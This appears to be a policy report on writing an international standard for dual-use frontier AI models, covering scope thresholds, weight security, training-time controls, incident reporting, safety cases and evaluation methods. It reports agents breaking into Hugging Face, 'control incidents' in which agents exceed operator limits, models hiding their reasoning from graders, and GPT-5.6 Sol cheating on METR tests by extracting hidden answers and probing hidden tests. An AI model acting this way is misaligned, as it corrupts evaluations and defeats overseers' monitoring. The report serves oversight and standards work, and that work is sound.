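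After a model's initial training on text, developers continue with reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters is trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the EU line, but another 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would put the model over it. The EU and California both count later training by the developer, and the Commission expects developers to keep a running total throughout the model's life. A standard should do the same, although the total would still not distinguish training on cyberattacks from training on recipes.

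Distillation is harder to handle. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* defines it as training a smaller model to replicate the behaviour of a more sophisticated one. If a developer distilled the 400-billion-parameter model into one with 30 billion parameters, using 5 trillion tokens, the new training would take 9 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the original total, and the small model might keep much of the dangerous skill. The Commission's broad reading of "model" appears to deal with this when the same company trains both models, because it treats later development as part of the original model's lifecycle. But a rival that trains its own model on the large model's answers is a separate developer, and its total could stay well below the threshold.

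The total excludes inference-time compute, the computing used to run a finished model. A user can let the model reason for longer, or run it a thousand times and keep the best answer, so a model below the threshold may perform as well as one above it. The developer may not control how much computing users buy.

Compute thresholds also become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. As methods improve, developers can also reach a given capability with less compute,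 so a fixed threshold can cover too many harmless models and still miss dangerous ones. A published ISO standard can go five years before its scheduled review, so a committee should keep any compute threshold in a separate document that it can change quickly.

### Drawing the line by measured capability

A capability test measures the danger more directly. It would cover a distilled model that was good enough at dangerous tasks, even if the model cost little to train.

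The US government now takes this approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed in June, directs officials to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and the Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major companies decline or officials set narrow criteria.

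Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know beforehand whether the order covers them. The order lets a developer ask about a model it is still building, but this mainly helps companies already in touch with Washington. By August the administration had drawn up a framework for applying the order and decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either.

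Some secrecy is reasonable because a public set of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But assessors in Brazil or Japan could not apply a threshold that only American officials know. An international standard could state the capability threshold and keep the test questions confidential.

Developers also can't run capability tests until they have trained a model. A developer has to run the tests to find out whether a standard that requires tests applies to it, and careless testing that misses a capability would exempt it. The American benchmark covers only cyber capability, so it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology.

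### Drawing the line by the size of the developer

SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A revenue threshold is simple to check from a company's accounts, and it spares start-ups and universities costs that a large company could easily afford.

Harm does not depend on the developer's revenue. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything, and a small firm can distil a large firm's model. Size is a better basis for deciding how much a covered developer must do than for deciding whether the standard covers it. NIST's draft similarly allows developers to apply its practices differently according to their size and resources.

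The most workable scope would probably use training compute to determine which models must be tested, so that developers know before training, and capability to determine which of those models need the full set of safeguards. A developer's size would affect the amount of paperwork but not whether a dangerous model is covered. The standard would also need a way to cover a model below the compute threshold when there is evidence of danger, much as the Commission can designate one.

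### The model or the whole system

The 2023 order defines an AI model as a component of an information system, and an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that uses AI. A chatbot is a system that contains a model, instructions, filters and perhaps a web browser or the ability to run code.

Defining coverage by model makes sense because one model can be inside thousands of products. If the standard covered only systems, each product maker would have to assess the same weights, usually with less information than the developer has. But a model on its own can look safer than it is. A model that can only describe an attack may be able to carry it out once it has access to a code editor and a network. The standard should therefore cover the model but judge its capability with the tools that a user could readily attach. A model with filters should stay in scope, for the same reason that the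 2023 order covers models released with safeguards.

### Open weights

The strongest reason to cover open models is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its refusals and the developer cannot recall it. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from transparency duties, but not those with systemic risk. By contrast, Axios reported that the 2026 American framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release.

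Supporters of openness argue that restrictions need evidence of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. NTIA found the evidence insufficient to justify restricting open weights at the time, but it recommended keeping the option open. The Manhattan Institute argues for openness on commercial grounds. It reports that Chinese laboratories have become the global default for open-weight models, and it wants American companies to release more of their own on a regular schedule.

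These arguments are about whether to restrict open models, not whether to test them. The Manhattan Institute itself would make each release conditional on an independent risk evaluation. A standard that exempted open models would miss much of what Chinese developers release, and mistakes with open models are the hardest to correct. The standard should cover these models and require the assessment before publication, while the developer can still decide not to release.

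### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that does this becomes responsible as a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), this is judged case by case, but a change is presumed significant if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

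For the model in the worked example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Modifiers often don't know the original figure. If the model has systemic risk, they can use a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A modifier above the limit takes on all the systemic-risk obligations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

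This rule covers companies that are practically building a new model. It does little about people who strip out safeguards, because that takes so little computing. Fine-tuning all 400 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of harmful examples would need about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or one 500,000th of the limit. The phrase "could be easily modified" in the American definition handles this better, because it requires the original developer to consider such changes before release. A standard could combine the two by making the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications that need little computing, and treating anyone who makes a modification that needs a lot as a developer too.

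### Models used only inside the company

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. Someone could steal the weights, or the model could misbehave while its developer uses it internally. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. The 2023 order accounted for this risk by requiring companies to report planned training and who possessed the weights, whether or not they intended to release the model.

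The EU's position on unreleased models is less clear. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, and Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act. The American framework is weakest on this point. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so a model kept for internal work might never be reviewed.

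Developers can fairly object that they produce too many experimental versions to fully assess each one. The standard could instead cover each large training run once, from its start, and require a new assessment when the model becomes markedly more capable or is given wider access to the company's own systems.

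## Writing the requirements on development practices

Once a committee has settled which models the standard covers, it has to say what their developers must do. The most detailed existing text it could draw on is NIST's draft on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1. The draft has seven objectives, from identifying threats before training to publishing an account of how the company manages them. Under each objective, NIST lists practices, advice on carrying them out, and documents that could show a developer did so. The draft lost part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

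ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard, to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, includes risk management as one component. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU code of practice calls for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to write a framework, analyse each systemic risk, decide whether it is acceptable and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

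Developers have also published their own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December 2025, although twenty companies had by then agreed to the Seoul commitments. The frameworks cover dangers including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and the automation of AI research.

### What the safety frameworks and the standards each lack

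Companies wrote their frameworks quickly and largely apart from the standards system. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Microsoft's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's) with the main risk-management standards. It covers these five because they were among the longest established, and makes no claim about their quality. The standards include ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and one for medical devices, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not a focus. The comparison follows the usual steps of risk management, from assigning responsibility to dealing with the risk that remains after safeguards.

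The two kinds of document have a lot in common and differ mostly in what they leave out. Both say a company should name responsible people, decide in advance what would count as too much risk, assess the risks and act on the result.

| Topic | Safety frameworks | Risk-management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Name an officer or group; most say little about resources | Top management is accountable, a separate body oversees it, and the work must have enough resources |
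| Thresholds | Specific to dangerous capabilities, but often without reasons | Require reasons, but offer no thresholds for advanced AI |
| Outside testing | Often included, with varying triggers | Rarely included |
| Incident reports | Included in some | Not explicitly covered in ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Revision | Include a section on updates | Also require the company to keep improving the system |

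The most important gap is in the definition of "risk". A standard defines risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. A framework typically sets a threshold for what a model can do, often without explaining how a test result translates into severity or likelihood, so two companies could both label a model "high risk" and mean different things.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the rigour of the standards with the specific mechanisms in the frameworks. This is sensible, though they compared documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Merging the texts will also not be enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and that newer safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management or may even undermine it. For example, a medical-device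 maker can start from the device's intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including some its developer never thought of.

### Identifying threats and setting thresholds

NIST AI 800-1 asks developers to begin before training by looking at "proxy models", which are models already in use that probably have similar capabilities to the new one. The developer uses these to forecast what the new model will be able to do and to write a list of threat profiles. Each profile names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm.

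A criminal gang that wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom has to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code to exploit it, get in, encrypt the files and collect the money. A model might help greatly with the first two steps and not at all with the last. A hostile government has other aims and more resources, so the same skill at finding flaws would need a separate profile for that case.

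The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat, counting only the risk that the model adds beyond existing tools. NIST also suggests comparing past forecasts with what happened after similar models were released. This would make a good requirement, because an auditor could see from the record whether a developer had repeatedly underestimated its models. Checking whether a list of threats is complete is much harder, and the draft calls only for the developer to explain why it judged the coverage adequate.

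Developers should set thresholds before training, because a company that has already paid for a model and announced a launch date will be tempted to set the limit just above the model's score. The EU code calls for measurable risk tiers, while NIST leaves the tolerable level of risk to each organisation. A standard could also leave that level to the developer, but require it to record its thresholds and the reasons for them before the main training run, and to explain any later change. A company could still choose a reckless threshold, but outsiders would be able to see that it had. Common thresholds would be better, but nothing suggests that governments are close to agreeing on them.

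### Securing the weights, with a worked example

Stolen weights are as hard to control as published ones. NIST AI 800-1 therefore recommends that developers consider who might try to steal the weights, including their own staff, and where relevant have a red team try to break in. If a model's safety depends on keeping it confidential, the guidance says the company should develop it only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

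Most of the advice is looser. One recommendation is to "apply appropriate protections against insider threats". Its examples are limiting who can access the weights and requiring two people to act together. An auditor cannot judge whether a developer has met this recommendation, because the developer decides what is appropriate. The suggested documentation is a summary of the security measures, which would describe the controls without showing that they worked.

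A committee could turn the recommendation into three requirements:

1. The developer shall keep a current list of every person, service account and AI agent able to copy the weights of a covered model.
2. Any copy to a location outside the approved servers shall need the approval of two people on the list, neither of whom reports to the other.
3. The developer shall record every copy and attempted copy in a log that nobody on the list can alter, and shall keep the log for two years.

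*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the evidence an auditor might use into procedural (such as policies and control designs), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (such as logs and code). All three are useful for checking requirements on development practices.

| Requirement | Evidence | Not met if |
|---|---|---|
| List | The access policy, compared with permissions exported from the servers | Anyone off the list can copy the weights |
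| Two approvals | Thirty copies from the log, matched to approvals; a supervised attempt to copy with one approval | A copy lacks its second approval, or the attempt succeeds |
| Log | Storage settings, staff interviews, and a search for copies already known from other records | A known copy is missing, or someone on the list can delete an entry |

The figures of thirty copies and two years are illustrative, and a committee would have to choose its own. It would also have to decide where the auditor works. Technical evidence makes an audit more reliable but creates a further security risk, so the auditor should probably read the logs on the developer's premises and take no copies of them.

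Assessors can check the rewritten version, but it covers less than the original. A developer could satisfy all three requirements and still lose its weights to two employees working together, or to an outsider who broke into the approved servers. The requirements could also be too rigid for a company whose hardware makes copying impossible. NIST deals with this by accepting alternative practices if the developer documents them equally well and explains why they are at least as effective. A standard should include a similar clause and put the burden of proof on the developer.

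### Controlling risks during training and internal use

The draft NIST AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse of a model and excludes accidental harm. No malicious user directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a developer could have followed the draft closely and still been unprepared for them.

On 12 October the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stresses that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This fits how current models are trained, with agents running code and using tools before anyone has established how reliably they behave. AISI says it intends to work out good practice with developers rather than mandate requirements. That practice could later inform formal technical standards.

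Four days later, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's part came from CAISI, now renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

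The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the computer system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition excludes cases where an attacker has hijacked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. This distinction is reasonable for analysing causes but awkward for reporting, because a company that finds an agent sending data to a stranger may not know for weeks whether the agent was hijacked. A standard should require companies to report both kinds of incident.

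The practices are based on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Operators should give an agent only the access its task needs and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway. They can plant tripwires to detect agents that go out of bounds. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, after an incident, operators should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. Senior leaders should allow a run to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk.

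OpenAI's September guidelines set out similar rules for its own reinforcement-learning training. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends storing records of agents' activity where nobody can edit them, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. It also advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning could learn to hide it, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of warning.

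By November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the responsible approach at present is to train frontier models without live internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment. The company also says it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. These are one company's claims about its own conduct, made after a serious failure, but several would be easy to turn into requirements. An auditor can check whether a training cluster has a route to the internet. It is much harder to check whether the developer has avoided rewarding a model for cheating, because the auditor would have to examine many training tasks and decide what counts as cheating in each.

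Public pressure for rules at this stage is growing. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed controls on training and internal deployment, with enforceable containment, among ten gaps. OpenAI concedes that its new requirements slow its releases. Such delays make a voluntary safety standard slow to spread.

### Testing safeguards and deciding on release

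Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, blocking dangerous exchanges with filters, and limiting who may use the model. NIST describes them as often brittle, since a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply when someone rephrases it. Under the draft, developers should provide evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it.

Part of that evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could, and have similar time and expertise. Often the team cannot attempt the real harm, so it tries a substitute task, which NIST says should be at least as easy as the real one. If a skilled team fails at a task easier than making a pathogen, that is some evidence that an attacker would also fail to make the pathogen, but failing at a harder task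 is very little evidence of this.

The release decision should then rest on the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release. The margin should be wider for harms that are more severe or less certain. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer can add safeguards, test for longer, limit access or delay the release. The margin matters most for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall. NIST suggests first offering such a model through a controlled service to see how people use it.

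Ziosi and colleagues want companies to specify the possible decisions in advance, including stopping development, and to say who takes part in them. Existing frameworks vary on this. In the Anthropic framework they studied, a designated officer and the chief executive decided together whether certain measures were sufficient. OpenAI's framework gave an advisory group a role and a board committee oversight. A standard could allow either arrangement and require a signed record for each release that states the threshold, the test results, the remaining risk, any objections from staff and the name of the executive who accepted it. Signing would not guarantee a correct decision, but it may make executives more careful.

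### Monitoring and reporting incidents

NIST AI 800-1 recommends that developers use cheap automated scanning to look for misuse after a model's release, and have people review what the scan flags. This saves money and exposes fewer private conversations. It also recommends that developers test the scanner periodically, consider rehearsing their response to an emergency, promise not to sue outside researchers who report flaws in good faith, and offer rewards for such reports. An auditor could check most of these practices from documents. The scanning doesn't work for a model that people run on their own machines, so the developer of such a model depends on hosting platforms and on reports from the public.

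The NIST draft lets each developer define which misuse events it will report, and recommends that it share verified cases with incident databases and other developers. The October practices add that companies should voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible. Near-misses are worth including because they are probably more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses.

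An international standard could improve on this by setting definitions, a format and a deadline for reports. The EU code already sets shorter deadlines for more serious incidents. The committee would also have to decide who receives the reports. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect in *Trust but Verify* that many governments will want to hear when a model causes serious harm within their borders. If a company reported only to the US government, the governments of Kenya or Brazil would have to learn about harm in their own countries from the news.

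### Detailed rules, stated outcomes and safety cases

A committee again has to choose between a design standard and a performance standard. It can require two approvals for each copy of the weights, or it can require only that the developer keep the risk of theft low. Design standards are easier to audit and treat every developer alike, but they go out of date and can encourage a company to do only what the text says. Under a performance standard, someone has to judge whether the developer has achieved the required outcome.

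NIST AI 800-1 focuses heavily on outcomes. Its objectives are targets, and the practices under them are suggestions that a developer may replace. Many of its recommendations begin with "consider", and an auditor can hardly fault a company that considered a measure and decided against it. The opposite objection is that even this asks too much of developers, because a model is only one ingredient of an attack. NIST accepts much of this objection in the second draft, issued for further public comment, and its concessions make the draft fairer as guidance but harder to use as a standard. It counts only the risk a model adds, acknowledges that controls on physical materials may matter more, and gives tasks to cloud providers, app stores and others besides the developer. It also acknowledges that the science may not yet allow developers to meet some of the objectives in full.

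California's SB 53 takes a middle course, letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them while government bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues support this approach because it produces evidence for later rules, but they say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a company's framework should be. The approach depends on governments having the staff and access to verify what companies tell them.

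A safety case is a more demanding version of the same idea. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in which every claim rests on evidence or on further claims. Suppose a developer claims that offering a model through its website would not make a biological attack materially more likely. The developer might argue that the model cannot give an attacker significant help. If the model can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop the people who might try, and that nobody could avoid those safeguards by stealing the weights. A reviewer can challenge each part separately, for example by pointing out that the red team had two weeks when a real attacker could take a year.

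A safety case suits novel models because the developer chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is enough. But a company can write a persuasive case for a conclusion it has already reached. The methods are also immature. In September The Indian Express quoted OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. By November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, which suggests that a developer can at least start writing them.

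For now, a committee should write detailed rules where it already knows what good practice is, such as access to weights, isolation during training, record-keeping and incident reports. For the release decision, it could require a safety case and specify what the case must contain, including the assumptions behind each claim and the strongest evidence against that claim. The developer should also have to give the case to an outside reviewer who is competent to find its flaws and free to report them.

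## Writing the requirements on model evaluation

Developers decide whether to release a model partly based on test results, which depend heavily on how the evaluator sets up the test. A standard has to fix the most important setup choices, or at least require evaluators to record and explain them.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is the closest thing to an internationally agreed text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed it in July 2026 as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US agency NIST opened for comment in January with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring them), running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Both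 documents are voluntary.

The Network's practices deal with automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. They leave out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. They also leave out agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, though the Network says many of the practices apply to them. The omitted tests matter most for dual-use models, so a drafter could borrow the Network's procedure but would need other sources for much of the content. Some of those sources are being prepared. On 24 November 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft about uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and the Network's next guidance will concentrate on agents.

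### Where the institutes agree and where they don't

The Network's ten members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. They met in San Diego in late 2025, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which they agreed:

- Evaluators should state their objective before they design or run a test.
- They should publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work.
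- They should test either a model's best performance or its expected everyday performance, depending on the objective.
- They should check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and test conditions should resemble real use.
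- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

These are too general to serve as requirements, though hardly anyone would vote against them. A standard would have to state, for example, what an objective must contain.

The members left five questions open: whether an evaluation needs a "risk model" (an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm), what to prioritise on a limited budget, what to publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test whole systems rather than models. By their July meeting in Seoul, individual institutes had published their own answers to three of these questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises those answers. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible except dangerous datasets and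 details of successful attacks on safeguards. France's institute advises evaluators to work out which results would change a decision, and to start with cheap tests. Singapore's paper on testing whole systems recommends realistic test environments and a mix of rule-based, automated and human grading. None of these is a position of the whole Network.

A committee writing a standard for dual-use models could settle the question of risk models without waiting for the Network. Participants in San Diego pointed out that some evaluations, such as runs on public benchmarks, don't measure risk. But a dual-use evaluation does, and the threat profiles in NIST's guidance on misuse already provide the risk model.

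### The objective and the tasks

The Network asks evaluators to write down why they are running a test and then to define the "measurement construct", the specific ability they want to measure. For example, "taking over a small, undefended company network, starting from inside it" is specific enough to test, while "cyber risk" is too vague. The specific wording also makes it clear that the result will be little evidence of what a model could do against a well-defended bank.

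The evaluator then looks for tasks that measure the ability. The Network recommends inspecting the tasks by hand and checking that they are varied, sufficient in number, and neither too easy nor too hard. Evaluators should also consider contamination, which happens when a model's training data included the questions, so the model scores higher than it would on new ones. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces contamination.

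DualChem, a recent benchmark, does this. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company Scale AI and the US institute wrote 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses and kept them private. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%, so the benchmark has room to measure better models. But Scale's research lead said the team also wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model. Question-and-answer scores are indirect evidence of that at best, because a novice with a correct answer may still lack the equipment or skill to use it. Evaluators should have to report such a result as a measure of chemistry knowledge and base any claims about novices on a study that includes novices.

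A standard could require the evaluator to record the ability, its limits and the relevant threat profile before testing starts. The Network calls this preregistration in its glossary and describes it as best practice. Under this practice, evaluators write and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they begin work on the model. An assessor can check the date on the record. Preregistration also makes it harder for evaluators to run many tests and report only those that came out well.

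### Elicitation, settings and budget

A badly worded prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability that a determined attacker would find, so evaluators try different prompts, tools and settings to elicit it. Too little elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. Too much on the same tasks makes it look more dangerous than it is, because if an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

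The Network describes tuning prompts and settings on the tasks used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid it, the Network suggests dividing the tasks into three sets. With a benchmark of 200 tasks, an evaluator might look closely at 4 to see how the model behaves, use 150 for tuning, and keep 46 unseen for the final score. The suggested proportions, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, are only a rule of thumb, and they don't work for small benchmarks. AISI's main cyber suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so keeping a quarter for the final score would mean scoring the model on just one or two. A standard should require evaluators to keep the sets separate but let them choose the proportions.

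Evaluators also have to record the inference settings, which control how the model produces its answers. These include the amount of randomness, how much the model reasons before answering, and whether its safeguards are on. The record must include which company's servers ran the model, because providers sometimes run the same model in a weakened form.

A standard should require evaluators to state how many tokens a model could use on each task and whether its score was still rising at that limit. Otherwise a reader could take "the model failed" to mean that it can't do the task, when a criminal who let it use more tokens might succeed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits each task in its main cyber suite to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and that this understates what they can do. On its larger attack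 simulations it allows 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit.

The choice of harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions, can change a score even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

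| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

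TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% score with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Much of the apparent increase came from the change of harness. OpenAI had already measured the size of this effect on Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

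ARC Prize concludes that the two harnesses measure different things and now publishes both results. A standard for dual-use models should also require both kinds of result. A common harness lets evaluators compare models fairly, while the strongest setup that an attacker could readily obtain gives a better idea of the danger. If the results differ, the one from the stronger setup should determine which safeguards the model needs.

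The developer shouldn't be the only one who chooses the harness. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find settings that raised its puzzle score, but on a test of hacking ability a developer has a reason not to find such settings, because a high score can lead to expensive safeguards and a delayed release. The evaluator should therefore ask the developer for its best configuration and also try to improve on it.

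### Scoring, and what to do about cheating

A program can easily mark some answers, such as the secret text that a model retrieves by breaking into a computer. Evaluators often use another model to judge an essay-length plan. The Network says they should check such a judge against human markers on a representative sample. This would make a good requirement because an assessor could ask to see the sample.

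Evaluators must also decide how to combine repeated attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65). Either figure could appear in a report as the model's success rate. The 65% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 10% figure if the first failure sets off an alarm. Evaluators should use the threat profile to choose between them before seeing the results.

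Cheating is a harder problem. METR (2026) defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. On one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

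| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

All three figures come from the same attempts by the same model, yet the largest is about 24 times the smallest. The choice of figure also affects the model's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust, and instead relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the existing state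 of the art.

The right way to score cheating depends on what the test is for. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can write the program, so METR's usual method makes sense for measuring software skill. In a test of hacking ability, breaking out of the intended task may be the skill the evaluator wants to measure. The Network suggests ways to prevent and detect cheating, such as cutting off internet access and scanning transcripts, but no rule for scoring it. A standard could require evaluators to choose their main scoring rule beforehand and to publish the score with cheating counted both as failure and as success. If the two scores are far apart, readers will know not to rely much on either.

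METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators should record both, or another laboratory could repeat the test and get a different result without knowing why.

### How many runs are enough

AISI built a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network, a task AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

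Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's true success rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formulas are:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10:

centre = (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384 = 0.356

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.384 = 0.248

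The interval therefore runs from about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 gives about 31% to 83%. The simpler formula in many textbooks is unsuitable here because it gives an interval of zero width when a model fails every time, which would mean that ten failures were enough to show the model could never succeed.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
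| 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| 30 of 100 | 22 to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50 to 69% |

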